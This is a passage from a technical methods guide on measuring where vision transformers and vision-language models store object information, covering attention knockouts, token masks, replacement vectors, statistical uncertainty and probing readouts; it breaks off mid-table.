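In the second row, the class token attends to the object in layer 1 and the background token attends to the class token in layer 2, so object information reaches the background token even though it never attends to the object directly. In the fourth row, the block starts too late to remove what the background token received in layer 1.

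Real encoders have many more layers in which a relay can build up. Ma and colleagues analyze a similar simplified network, with attention and addition but no MLP, in which the class token keeps a fixed direction. They prove that if every patch gives the class token a weight of at least $\varepsilon$ in each layer, the largest relative difference between a patch and the class token is multiplied by at most $1 - \varepsilon/2$ per layer. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, at most 35% of the difference is left after ten layers. Real class tokens change direction, so the bound doesn't apply to them directly, but it illustrates how a modest weight in every layer can add up to a large effect.

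In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a vision-language model still gave the expected answer in 88.2% of cases when its gaze heads could not read the image at the colon. When the paper also blocked the tokens between the colon and an earlier token about the shape, the figure fell to 2.6%. Those tokens had evidently supplied the information that the colon could no longer get from the image. The first result alone might have suggested that the gaze heads hardly mattered.

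An experimenter can block a relay by stopping it from attending to the object or by stopping the background from attending to it. In the three-token example, stopping the class token from attending to the object also brings the background token to 0. For a whole image, it is more reliable to stop every token outside the object from attending to the object's tokens, starting in the first layer. No relay can then form, because a relay has to get information from the object before it can pass it on. The block must apply to the class token, any trained registers, and all background tokens together, since an unblocked patch of grass can pass object information to a blocked one.

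This complete block also changes the class token, which may then pass on less information about the rest of the image. Blocking background tokens from attending to the class token instead leaves the class token's access to the object intact, but it deprives the background of legitimate information about the scene. Comparing the results of the direct and complete blocks gives an estimate of how much object information traveled through relays.

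**Layer windows.** Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may already have passed between two tokens in a layer before the block, so they blocked several neighboring layers at a time: nine of GPT-2's 48 and five of GPT-J's 28. Neo and colleagues used overlapping windows of about ten layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* used groups of four and repeated the test with groups of six and with single layers. Blocking groups had larger effects than blocking single layers, particularly on identifying the object. Similarly, in the three-token example, blocking layer 1 alone reduces the background token's value by 0.444 and blocking layer 2 alone reduces it by 0.333. Blocking both reduces it by 0.833, which is more than the sum of the separate reductions (0.778 before rounding).

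A moving window of blocked layers works for finding when a transfer matters. Testing whether any transfer took place requires blocking attention in every layer from the first up to the readout. If blocking only a short window has no effect, the information may have arrived before or after it.

### What fills the gap

Blocking a connection leaves a gap in the reader's attention, and the experimenter has to decide what takes its place. Let $m_i$ be the share of attention that reader $i$ normally gives to the blocked sources, and let $g_i$ be what it receives from them:

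$$m_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij}, \qquad g_i = \sum_{j \in S} a_{ij} v_j$$

When the sources are an object's tokens, Kumar and Jain call $g_i$, joined across heads, the object-sourced update. The common substitutes compare as follows, where $o_i$ is the normal attention output.

| Substitute | Output for the reader | How it can leave the usual range |
|---|---|---|
| Renormalized weights (minus infinity before the softmax) | $(o_i - g_i)/(1 - m_i)$ | Everything else the token reads grows by the factor $1/(1 - m_i)$ |
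| Weights set to zero after the softmax | $o_i - g_i$ | The weights no longer sum to one, so the token may receive an unusually weak update |
| Mean keys and values | Attention recomputed with average vectors in place of the sources | Averages are smoother than real vectors and do not fit the rest of the image |
| Graded cap on attention to the sources | Part of $g_i$ remains, and the other weights grow to fill the rest | As with renormalized weights, but less, and some information still passes |

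Geva and colleagues note that setting the value vectors to zero blocks attention effectively as their method does. Both remove the blocked content, but they weight the remaining content differently. In the three-token example, zeroing the background token's weight on the object without renormalizing gives the background token 0 + (0 + 0.333)/3 = 0.111 of the object's content after two layers, instead of 0.167. Renormalizing raised the background token's weight on the class token from a third to a half, so more of the object's content reached it through the class token.

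Renormalizing the attention weights after blocking can reverse the direction of an effect. Suppose the object and background tokens cannot attend to the class token but can still attend to each other. With renormalized weights, they hold 1.5 and 0.5 after layer 1, and the background token ends at 0.5 + (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1.5. It holds only 1.0 with nothing blocked, because some of its attention then goes to the class token instead of the object token. If the blocked weights are set to zero without renormalizing, the background token ends at 0.333 + (1.333 + 0.333)/3 = 0.889. The renormalized result would suggest that the class token keeps object information out of the background, while the other would suggest that it brings some in.

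Kim and colleagues replace the keys and values of blocked image tokens with averages taken from the image tokens of 100 photographs, then recompute the attention so that querying tokens attend to the averages instead. They avoid zeros because a zero is arbitrary and doesn't reflect how image tokens are normally distributed. To block attention in only one direction, the experimenter must use the averages for the chosen querying tokens and keep the real keys and values for all others. Replacing whole tokens would instead change the information available to every later token.

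Ma and colleagues use a graded cap to limit how much patches read the class token $C$. For a patch $i$ and a maximum weight $\Omega$, the new weights are

$$\tilde a_{iC} = \min(a_{iC}, \Omega), \qquad \tilde a_{ij} = a_{ij}\,\frac{1 - \min(a_{iC}, \Omega)}{1 - a_{iC}} \quad (j \neq C)$$

In the DINOv2 model they studied, the patches that later developed abnormally long vectors gave the class token an average weight of 0.40 in layer 15. At that weight, a cap of 0.3 multiplies all other weights by 0.7/0.6 = 1.17, a cap of 0.1 multiplies them by 1.5, and a complete block by 1.67. Testing several caps gives a dose-response curve. If the readout changes steadily as the cap tightens, as token length did in their experiment, the change is less likely to come from a sudden breakdown of the network. The same formula can limit the total attention that background tokens give to an object if $m_i$ replaces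 $a_{iC}$ and the same scaling is applied to each of the object's tokens.

No substitute gives the network an input that was common in training. Piseno and colleagues dealt with this by fine-tuning their robot model with the mask in place. That is sensible for a robot, but it would spoil a test of where information comes from, because the fine-tuned network may have learned to do without the blocked connection, and the test is about what the original network sends through it. Ma and colleagues raise the related problem that blocking a connection after training cannot undo the effect that training with it open has already had on the weights.

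### Comparison blocks

When the object block stops a background token from attending to 46 object tokens, the simplest comparison is to block its attention to 46 randomly chosen background tokens in the same layers and heads, and to repeat this with several random draws. Kumar and Jain propose this kind of comparison between background tokens as the next step for their own work. If the random block lowers the readout nearly as much as the object block, the drop is weak evidence that the readout depends on the object tokens in particular.

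Blocking the same number of connections can disturb the model by different amounts. Suppose that a lawn token gives 40% of its attention to the dog's 46 tokens but only 5% to 46 random lawn tokens (the numbers are invented). Renormalizing then multiplies its other weights by 1.67 if the dog tokens are blocked and by 1.05 if the random lawn tokens are blocked. A second comparison should therefore remove about the same share of attention, even if this takes more tokens. This match is also needed when weights are set to zero without renormalizing, because the share removed determines how much the update can weaken. When the knockout uses mean keys and values, the comparison replaces the keys and values of an equal number of background tokens with their averages. When it uses a graded cap, the comparison caps a random group of source tokens in the same way.

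For blocks in the other direction, the control must also remove as many connections as the block does. An object token that can attend only to itself and the other 45 object tokens should be compared with one that can attend only to itself and 45 random image tokens. Removing only a few random connections would not reproduce the disruption caused by losing 92% of its sources.

Published knockouts have seldom met this standard. Neo and colleagues compared blocking the object's tokens with blocking all the other image tokens, which removes many more connections. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* used random groups of equal size as a comparison when it removed tokens, but it compared its knockout results with the unmodified model. A large effect confined to a few layers is still hard to explain as general damage, because blocking the same number of connections in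 other layers serves as a partial comparison.

### The reading-order control

In a language model with a causal mask, image tokens enter row by row from the top left, and none can attend to later tokens. This provides a comparison that needs no intervention. Suppose the dog's first token is the fifth in row 10 of LLaVA's 24 by 24 grid. The 9 × 24 + 4 = 220 image tokens before it cannot attend to the dog's tokens in any layer of the language model. They also cannot get information from the dog's tokens indirectly, because every token they can attend to also comes before the dog. If they hold the dog's identity, it came from the encoder, or the language model inferred it from the context they contain.

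This assumes that no text before the image mentions a dog. The control also leaves broadcast in the encoder and context inference mixed together.

It is better to follow the same tokens through the layers than to compare the 220 tokens before the dog with those after it, because the earlier ones come from the top of the photograph, where there may be more sky than lawn. If object information grows in the later background tokens but stops growing when they cannot attend to the dog tokens, the language model was moving it there. The earlier tokens are useful for checking the code, because blocking attention to the dog tokens in the language model must leave their vectors unchanged except for rounding. Any other difference means the mask is wrong.

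Some models lack this control because their image tokens can attend to one another in both directions. According to *From Drop-off to Recovery* (2026), PaliGemma allows this among all input tokens, including the prompt. Its image tokens can therefore get information from the word "dog" in a question about a dog, so an experimenter also has to block attention from image tokens to the prompt. *From Drop-off to Recovery* also tests a narrower change that allows two-way attention only among image tokens and keeps causal attention for everything else. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) makes the same change, on the grounds that image patches have no natural order in time.

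To check whether a model applies a causal mask to image tokens, an experimenter can change the last image token at the language model's input and see whether the first image token changes in a later layer. Under a causal mask, it cannot. Some models, such as InternVL-3.5 with its tiles and reduced whole image, receive several views of a photograph. In these models, a token counts as earlier only if it comes before the object's tokens from every view, because a patch of sky in the second view may follow the dog in the first.

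## Choosing images, object masks and comparison tokens

If a model can name a dog from the lawn and the leash alone, it may still do so after an experimenter removes all of the dog's tokens, regardless of where the model stores the dog's identity. Experimenters therefore keep only photographs in which the model names the object before they hide it but not after.

### Filtering out answers from context

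Neo and colleagues, who hid the object under noise, started with the training images of COCO, a large set of photographs with object masks. They kept images with fewer than four annotated objects, including one of 1,000 to 2,000 square pixels that was the only object of its kind in the image. After the noise filter, 4,318 images remained. They reported that the object covered about 2 to 4% of the image, which matches an image of 224 by 224 pixels. At LLaVA-1.5's resolution of 336 by 336 pixels, the same areas would be 0.9 to 1.8% of the image.

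*Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* painted the object out instead. It started with 6,403 objects from COCO's validation images, after correcting the annotations and excluding very small and very large objects. Only 2,248 (35%) passed the filter in all three of its models. The filter should have ensured that the models named all of these objects before any tokens were removed, but they listed the object in only 58 to 83% of cases. The paper doesn't explain the gap. Different prompts for the filter and the test could produce it, so using the same prompt and settings for both is safest.

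Noise that exactly covers an object leaves its silhouette visible, and *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) shows that the shape of a mask alone can reveal the object's class. The noise may also confuse the model and stop it from naming the object, even when the context would have been enough to identify it. For this reason, *What Do They See?* (2026) prefers photorealistic inpainting to color fills and blurring.

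Inpainting can leave traces, such as the object's shadow or reflection outside the mask. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, had five people rate three removal programs on road scenes. The program that can also edit shadows and glare beyond the mask averaged 4.61 out of 5, and the other two averaged 3.40 and 3.65. Manalu and colleagues still checked the edits and rejected any that revealed the object, for example through the red glare of a removed car's taillights. The result may also depend on what the inpainting program tends to fill in. *Revealing the Gap in Human and VLM Scene Description* (2026) tested this by remaking all its edited scenes with a very different program, and its main finding held.

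Filtering images by the model's answers is suitable only if the experiment also measures answers. *MissingBench-Verified* (2026) removed one essential part from the object in each of 452 photographs and found that vision-language models often still report the part as visible. In the one model it examined internally, the hidden vectors distinguished edited from original photographs better than the answers did. For an experiment with a probe, it is better to keep all the photographs and treat the painted-out versions as a separate condition.

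### What the filter does to the results

Filtered results apply to objects that the model can identify only by seeing them. In an invented example, a model names the object in 800 of 1,000 photographs and still names it in 300 of those after the object has been painted out. The filter keeps the other 500. If removing the object's tokens stops the model from naming the object in 350 of these 500 and in none of the 300, the loss is 350/500 = 70% in the filtered set, but 350/800 = 44% among all the photographs in which the model originally named the object.

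The filter tends to select objects in unexpected places, such as a dog on a truck. It also tends to select photographs in which the model was already barely confident, because a small disturbance is enough to change the answer. Almost any later intervention will change those answers too, so a comparison with random tokens is essential. To describe ordinary photographs, an experimenter should also run the test on those the filter rejected because of context, and report the two groups separately.

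### From a pixel mask to a set of tokens

If $\Omega_i$ is the set of pixels in patch $i$ and $M$ is the object's mask, the share of the patch that the object covers is

$$r_i = \frac{|\Omega_i \cap M|}{|\Omega_i|}$$

Under the any-overlap rule, a token is an object token if $r_i > 0$. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* uses this rule. So does *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of spatial questions that reuses much of the same design. *The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) requires $r_i > 0.5$.

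*Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* (2026) uses a third rule, which assigns each token to the segment that covers the largest share of its patch. This differs from the majority rule when no segment covers more than half the patch. For example, the token for a patch that is 40% dog, 35% grass and 25% fence is assigned to the dog only under this rule.

The choice matters a lot for small objects. Suppose a 336-pixel image is divided into a 24 by 24 grid of 14-pixel patches, and a dog fills a rectangle 50 pixels wide and 40 pixels high, starting 100 pixels from the left edge and 200 from the top. The dog overlaps four columns of patches, covering 12, 14, 14 and 10 pixels of their width, and four rows, covering 10, 14, 14 and 2 pixels of their height.

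| Rule | Tokens | Dog pixels left out (of 2,000) | Background pixels included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any overlap | 16 | 0 | 1,136 |
| More than half | 12 | 100 | 452 |
| Entirely on the dog | 4 | 1,216 | 0 |
| Any overlap plus one ring | 36 | 0 | 5,056 |

Of the 16 tokens that touch the dog, 12 are boundary tokens. Four of these form the bottom row, which contains a strip of dog only two pixels high. If the dog were two pixels higher in the image, the any-overlap rule would exclude that row and select 12 tokens instead of 16.

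The any-overlap rule is better for removing an object, as it is for blocking attention, although more than a third of the area it removes in this example is lawn. When measuring what object tokens contain, the results for the four interior tokens are worth reporting separately. The mask must be cropped, padded and resized in the same way as the photograph, or it will select the wrong patches.

Shrinking or expanding the object's token set by one ring shows how much the result depends on the object's edge. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models*, dropping the outermost ring from the set lowers its average share of LLaVA's image tokens from 8% to 3%, so more than half of a typical object's tokens lie at its edge. Adding one ring raises the share to 14%, and adding two raises it to 21%. Neo and colleagues' objects are smaller, averaging 12.6 tokens, or 33.4 with one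 added ring and 60 with two. A larger set may therefore have a larger effect simply because more tokens are removed. To test the ring itself, the experimenter can compare removing the object's tokens plus the ring with removing the object's tokens plus the same number of distant background tokens (about 21 for Neo and colleagues' objects).

### Merged tokens and several views

InternVL-3.5 merges patches in groups of four before the language model, so its thumbnail of the whole photograph has 16 by 16 tokens. If the photograph is square, the dog from the example touches 12 of these 256 tokens, of which two lie entirely on the dog and the other ten are boundary tokens.

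The model receives the photograph both as a thumbnail and as high-resolution tiles. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* allowed up to six tiles. The experimenter has to map the mask onto the thumbnail and each tile separately, then remove the object from all of them, because the thumbnail alone or the tiles alone are almost enough for the model to name the object.

The encoder processes each tile on its own, so a lawn token in a tile without any part of the dog cannot have received information from the dog's patches in the encoder. If a probe can still identify the dog from that token at the encoder's output, the information must come from context, including traces such as a shadow. Lawn tokens in the thumbnail could also have received it by broadcast from the dog's patches. But the tiles and the thumbnail differ in resolution, so a difference in probe results between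 them is only suggestive.

### Comparison tokens

Removing an object's tokens may lower the readout because of how many tokens are removed, because they cover a compact region of the image, or because some of their vectors are unusually influential. Each comparison set tests one of these alternative explanations.

| Tokens removed instead | Explanation tested | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Random background tokens, equal in number | Losing this many tokens is enough to harm the model | The tokens are scattered, so their neighbors can make up for them |
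| A background block with the object's shape | A hole of this shape is enough to harm the model | The block may cover a less informative part of the scene |
| Tokens with the highest integrated gradients | A few influential tokens matter, wherever they are | The set can include many object tokens |
| High-norm tokens | The model relies on global information stored in the background | Other background tokens may hold global information too |
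| Background next to the object | Shadows, errors in the mask or nearby copies carry the identity | These sources remain mixed together |
| Background far from the object | Context or long-range broadcast carries the identity | The tokens differ in position and content |

Published studies usually draw random comparison tokens from the whole image. With 46 object tokens among 576, a random set of 46 would contain 46 × 46/576 = 3.7 object tokens on average, so it is better to draw only from the background. A contiguous block is a stricter test than scattered tokens. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, notes that nearby patches have correlated features. A model can therefore use neighboring tokens to make up for a scattered missing token more easily than for one in the middle of a missing block.

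**Integrated gradients.** This method estimates how much each token contributes to an answer. It moves all the image tokens gradually from an uninformative baseline $\bar x$ to their real values $x$, and adds up how strongly the answer's score $F$ responds to token $i$ along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - \bar x_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} F\big(\bar x + \alpha (x - \bar x)\big)\, d\alpha$$

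Neo and colleagues approximated the integral in 50 steps, using the score the model gave "Yes" when asked whether the object was in the image. If removing the object's tokens does more damage than removing an equal number of top-ranked tokens, location is a better guide to the information than this ranking. The ranking may be poor, though, so the rest of the image could still matter. Ranking only the background tokens and removing the top ones is a cleaner test of whether some of them matter.

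**High-norm tokens.** Neo and colleagues and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* both select tokens whose norm is more than two standard deviations above the mean. In LLaVA, Neo and colleagues get about three tokens per image this way, and *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* gets about 1% of tokens. Neo and colleagues describe selecting from the adapter's outputs, whereas Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens in the encoder. The adapter may not preserve the order of the norms, so an experimenter should check that the same tokens have high norms in both places. If removing these few tokens has no effect, the global information may still be available from ordinary background tokens.

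**Near and far background.** Tokens close to the object are also more likely to lie near the center of the photograph and to show the surface the object rests on. Singal controls for such confounds by sorting cases into bins, for example by object size, measuring the effect within each bin and averaging the results. The same procedure can match near and far tokens on their position in the image. The background can also be divided by reading order. *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models* (Li, Ye and colleagues, 2025) used the image tokens before the object as a control group in 500 COCO images.

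### What to put in a removed token's place

Neo and colleagues replaced every removed token with the same vector, the average over image tokens from 50,000 photographs in the ImageNet collection. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* and Liu and colleagues also used an ImageNet average. Neo and colleagues chose it to keep the vector's length in the normal range, but averaging shortens vectors unless they are all the same. If $\mu$ is the average of vectors $x$, then

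$$\|\mu\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\,\|x - \mu\|^2$$

An average of token vectors can be shorter than the vectors themselves. For example, (5, 0) and (0, 5) both have length 5, but their average, (2.5, 2.5), has length of about 3.5. The average is still closer to a normal token than a zero vector is. Dozens of identical neighboring tokens are also unusual, and the model may treat them as a featureless patch rather than as missing information.

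Zero may not be a neutral replacement value. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) points out that zero can be so unusual inside a network that it acts as a strong signal. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both zeros and averages on the components of a language model. With zeros, more components had to be kept intact to preserve performance, which suggests that zeros also damaged parts of the model that the task needed.

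A resampled token, which comes from another image, has a normal length and a realistic combination of features. *Circuit Breaking* acknowledges that random samples may be preferable to averages, because an average can be an abnormal input. But a resampled token also brings in content from its own image. If it comes from a cat, the model may report a cat, so the answer can change because of what was added as well as what was removed. Using tokens from several other images for each photograph and averaging the scores reduces the influence of any one image. These arguments come from work on language models' internal components, so they don't settle which substitute is best for image tokens.

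Dropping a token before the first encoder layer avoids the need for a replacement vector. Jain and colleagues found that a small vision transformer usually kept its original prediction even when they dropped large parts of the image. Blacking out the pixels disturbed it more than dropping the tokens did. Retraining it with half the patches missing hardly changed its behavior, so missing tokens don't seem to be unfamiliar input for such a network.

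Vision transformers can still react badly to blacked-out patches. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, report a transformer that recognized a brain tumor in a scan but switched to "healthy" when they blacked out irrelevant patches and left the tumor visible. The bias depended strongly on how much of the image they removed. They measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class $c$ after the removal, $p'(c)$, with how often it did so before, $p(c)$:

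$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p) = \sum_c p'(c) \ln \frac{p'(c)}{p(c)}$$

If a model predicts "tumor" and "healthy" equally often on intact scans but 20% and 80% of the time after removals, the KL divergence of the second distribution from the first is 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.19. It is zero if the removals don't change how often the model gives each answer. An experimenter can compute this divergence for random removals with each substitute and prefer the substitute with the lowest value.

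Experimenters can also drop image tokens just before the language model, as *Seeing without Looking* (2026) does with LLaVA-1.5 and other models. This shortens the sequence, so every later token moves to an earlier position unless the experimenter keeps the original position numbers. The shift matters because the language model has to infer the rows of the image from the order of the tokens.

Every substitute has its own side effects, so a result is more convincing if it holds for several. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026), a study of whether models use special "thought" tokens, offers three good ones: zeros, random vectors, and random vectors with the same mean and spread as the vector they replace. For object tokens, the most informative pair is probably the dataset average and the tokens from the same positions in the painted-out photograph.

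### How many images, and how to state the uncertainty

A result may come from fewer images than the filtered dataset contains. Neo and colleagues' figures for LLaVA-1.5's descriptions and yes-or-no answers are all whole multiples of 1/39, or of 1/41 for random tokens. This suggests that they come from about 40 images, although the filtered set has 4,318. A loss in 13 of 39 images (33%) has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 21% to 49%.

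Repeating an experiment with different random tokens shows how much the choice of tokens matters, but not how much the result depends on the choice of images. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* repeated its random removals with three seeds and reports the standard deviation across them. For LLaVA-7B with 8% of tokens removed, classification accuracy was 56.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The standard error from having only 2,248 objects is about $\sqrt{0.566 \times 0.434 / 2248}$, or 1.0 point, more than three times as large. The paper also repeated the experiment on 1,957 objects from Pascal VOC, which tests whether the result holds on another collection of images. Neither the standard deviation nor the standard error measures this.

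Because each photograph goes through every condition, the uncertainty should be computed for the difference within photographs. Suppose that, in 400 photographs with one object each, removing the object's tokens destroys 120 answers that survive random removal, while the reverse happens in 20. The difference is (120 − 20)/400 = 25 points, and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{400}\sqrt{120 + 20 - \frac{(120 - 20)^2}{400}} = 0.027$$

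which gives a 95% interval of about 20 to 30 points.

If some photographs contribute several objects, those objects are not independent, and the experimenter should bootstrap over photographs instead. The experimenter draws photographs at random with replacement, keeping all of a photograph's objects together, recomputes the difference, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval. If each photograph has several random token sets, the experimenter should average their results before the bootstrap, since extra token sets don't add photographs.

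To estimate a single percentage to within 5 points with 95% confidence, an experiment needs at most about 385 independent photographs, because $0.25 \times (1.96/0.05)^2 = 384$. If only 35% of candidates pass the context filter, it needs about 1,100 candidates to get that many. Comparing small and large objects, or near and far background within each size group, requires up to 385 photographs that pass the filter in every group.

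## Measuring whether a token identifies the object

After a knockout, different readouts can give different results for the same token. Suppose a knockout stops the lawn tokens from attending to the dog tokens. A classifier trained on unblocked tokens may no longer detect "dog" in the lawn tokens, while a new classifier trained on the blocked tokens still does. Experimenters mostly use five readouts.

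| Readout | How it tests for "dog" | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Fits one set of weights per class to labelled tokens | Can pick up information that the model does not use |
| The classifier's own head | Applies the weights that normally turn the class token into class scores | Training usually did not fit these weights to image tokens |
| Similarity to a text label | Compares the token with CLIP's vector for "a photo of a dog" | Same as for the classifier's head |
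| Vocabulary decoding | Applies the weights with which a language model picks its next word | May return a guess at the next word, and an exact match misses related words |
| The model's answer | Checks whether the generated text names a dog | Does not show which tokens hold the information |

Only the model's answer measures behavior. The other readouts describe what a token contains.

### Class identifiability

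An image classifier has a matrix $E$ that turns the final class token into one score per class. Vilas and colleagues apply this matrix to an image token $x_i$ instead, which gives the scores $p_i = E x_i$, and sort the classes from highest to lowest score. Their class identifiability score for token $i$ of image $j$ is

$$r_i^j = 1 - \frac{\text{position of } c_j \text{ in the sorted list}}{|C|}$$

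Here $c_j$ is the correct class, $|C|$ is the number of classes, and positions start at zero. With 1,000 classes, a token scores 1 if the correct class ranks first and 1 − 9/1000 = 0.991 if it ranks tenth.

An average of these scores can overstate how well tokens identify the object. Random rankings average about 0.5, and a token still scores 0.9 when 100 wrong classes rank above the right one. The class identifiability rate is stricter because it counts only tokens that score exactly 1, which would happen by chance 0.1% of the time. In the final layer, the rate ranged from 52.09% to 90.35% across seven models. The highest rate came from a model with only 100 classes. The lowest came from a model that classifies the average of its image tokens instead of a class token, perhaps because only the average has to identify the class.

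The smallest model, ViT-B/32, classified 81.71% of images correctly, but in 95.58% of images at least one image token ranked the correct class first. Each image has dozens of tokens, and so many chances for a hit, but some misclassified images evidently still had at least one token that ranked the correct class first.

CLIP has no fixed list of classes. The experimenter encodes a label with CLIP's text encoder to get a vector $t$, projects the image token into the same space with CLIP's matrix $W$, and computes the cosine similarity:

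$$s_i = \frac{(W x_i) \cdot t}{\|W x_i\| \, \|t\|}$$

### Frozen and refitted probes

A knockout can change the format of a token's information as well as its amount. In an invented example, a probe outputs "dog" when one entry of the token exceeds 2 and "cat" otherwise. In the intact model, that entry is 3 for dogs and 1 for cats. A block that weakens the attention update might reduce these values to 1.5 and 0.5. A frozen probe, trained on the intact model and applied unchanged, then misclassifies every dog as a cat. A refitted probe, trained again on tokens from the blocked model, learns a threshold of 1 and classifies every animal correctly.

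Information can also survive in another part of the vector. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) gives the example of a network that stores a value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe uses the first entry and an intervention leaves $(0, y)$, the frozen probe fails, but a refitted one recovers $y$ perfectly from the second entry. Jiang saw this in small sequence models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd number of ones. After Jiang deleted the direction a probe relied on, a refitted probe recovered the original accuracy in every case tested. In one case, accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion and 0.988 after refitting.

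Language-model experiments show that the choice of probe can greatly affect the score. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through further training on code. A frozen probe's score fell from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), frozen probes reached 20.6 to 28.9% accuracy on new numbered text but only 11.1 to 12.2% without numbering. Both papers warn against treating such drops as measurements of lost information.

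After a knockout, the two probes together are more informative than either one:

- If the frozen probe still works, the information survives in its original format.
- If only the refitted probe works, linearly readable information remains, but in a different format or from a different source.
- If both fail, no linearly readable information remains as far as the probes can detect, though a nonlinear classifier might still find some.

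A probe trained on intact lawn tokens may rely on information broadcast from the dog, while a refitted probe may rely on the leash instead. The experimenter should therefore refit a probe in every condition, including the one with the dog painted out, and compare their accuracies. Each probe needs the same number of training examples, since a probe with fewer may do worse for that reason alone. The test photographs must be separate from the training ones.

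One check compares vectors directly, without a probe. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* altered the vectors in one stretch of text and compared later vectors with those from an unaltered run. When it blocked all other tokens from attending to that stretch after layer 6, the difference at later positions was exactly zero. For the dog, the experimenter encodes the original and the painted-out photograph while blocking every other token from attending to the dog's patches, starting in the first layer. If the two photographs differ only within those patches, all the other tokens must be identical apart from rounding, so no classifier could recover anything from them that came from the dog's pixels.

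### When the background scores higher than the object

A classifier's head and a CLIP label are both frozen readouts, and most models' training fits them only to the class token. Schaffer and colleagues tested whether they nonetheless give an object's own tokens higher scores than the background. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of object tokens, $\mathcal{M}^c$ is the set of background tokens, and $\mathcal{S}(T_j)$ is the score of token $j$ for the correct class, the two averages are

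$$\mathcal{S}_{\text{obj}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{M}} \mathcal{S}(T_j), \qquad \mathcal{S}_{\text{bg}} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}^c|} \sum_{j \notin \mathcal{M}} \mathcal{S}(T_j)$$

Their main measure, $\mathcal{A}$, is the share of images in which $\mathcal{S}_{\text{obj}}$ is greater than $\mathcal{S}_{\text{bg}}$. They call a model aligned if $\mathcal{A}$ is at least 66.7%, inverted if it is below 33.3%, and "unexplainable" in between. For most models they used the second-to-last layer, because the image tokens of the last layer no longer affect the output. DINOv2's classifier does use those tokens, so for DINOv2 they used the last layer.

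| Model | Images in which object tokens score higher |
|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, a standard classifier | 98.4% |
| DeiT-B/16 | 92.2% |
| DINOv2-L/14 | 63.5% |
| DINOv2-L/14 with trained registers | 41.1% |
| ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training | 6.4% |
| CLIP-L/14 | 4.3% |
| DeiT-S/16 | 1.4% |

Most classifiers were aligned, while every model trained like CLIP was inverted, with at most 22.5%. But the type of model alone does not determine the result, since DeiT-B and DeiT-S are two sizes of the same classifier and fall at opposite ends of the range.

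Schaffer and colleagues ruled out several simple explanations for the inversion. DeiT-S, an inverted model, classified 90.6% of the images correctly, so poor classification is not the cause. Vector length is not the cause either, since replacing raw scores with cosine similarity raised the share only from 6.4% to 8.4% in the ViT-B/16 with sharpness-aware training. Trained registers had no consistent effect, lowering the share in DINOv2-L/14 but raising it from 75.6% to 96.8% in the larger DINOv2-g/14.

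An intermediate share can be an average over groups of classes with different results. In DINOv2-L/14, images of animals fell in the unexplainable range and images of other things were aligned, so experimenters should report $\mathcal{A}$ separately for groups of classes.

To study the causes, Schaffer and colleagues trained small 12-layer transformers on artificial images, each with an 8 by 8 pixel object placed at random in a 20 by 20 field of noise. The most important setting was how much the object's pixels varied compared with the noise. Classifiers tended to be aligned when the object varied less than the noise, inverted when it varied more, and unexplainable when the two were similar. Models trained to match images with a second set of vectors tended to be inverted at both extremes and aligned in the middle.

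These were only tendencies. In one configuration, three training runs that differed only in random seed produced one aligned, one inverted and one unexplainable model. Because the noise was independent of the object, context inference cannot explain the inverted maps in these experiments.

### Why identical outputs allow different maps

Schaffer and colleagues also proved that a model can classify optimally with any of the three kinds of map. Their toy model receives an image of $N$ patches, one of which shows the object. Each image token starts with one entry per class, and the entry $e_{i,n}$ measures the evidence that patch $n$ shows class $i$. In the single attention layer, every token attends equally to all tokens, and the value matrix multiplies what they read by $(N+1)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a number that can vary freely within limits. Every token therefore receives the same update:

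$$\alpha v_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_{n=1}^{N} e_{i,n}$$

An image token adds this to its own evidence and ends up with $e_{i,n} + \alpha v_i$. The class token starts with no evidence for any class and ends up with $\alpha v_i$. The head then divides by $\alpha$. This gives $v_i$ for the class token whatever $\alpha$ is, so the model's output never changes. But for an image token it gives

$$v_i + \frac{e_{i,n}}{\alpha}$$

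If $\alpha$ is positive, a patch with more evidence for the class gets a higher score, and the map is aligned on average. If $\alpha$ is −1 or lower, such a patch gets a lower score, and the map is inverted on average. As $\alpha$ moves far from zero in either direction, the patch's own evidence stops affecting its score, and the scores become equal.

The paper's head also takes a logarithm and adds a constant for each class, which makes the predicted probabilities exactly optimal. The example below omits the logarithm because leaving it out doesn't change the chosen class or the three kinds of map. Suppose the dog's patch has evidence of 6 for "dog" and 0.5 for "cat", and two lawn patches each have evidence of 1 for both classes. The class token's scores in every row are then the sums, 8 for "dog" and 2.5 for "cat".

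| $\alpha$ | Dog's token: "dog" / "cat" | Lawn token: "dog" / "cat" | Map for "dog" |
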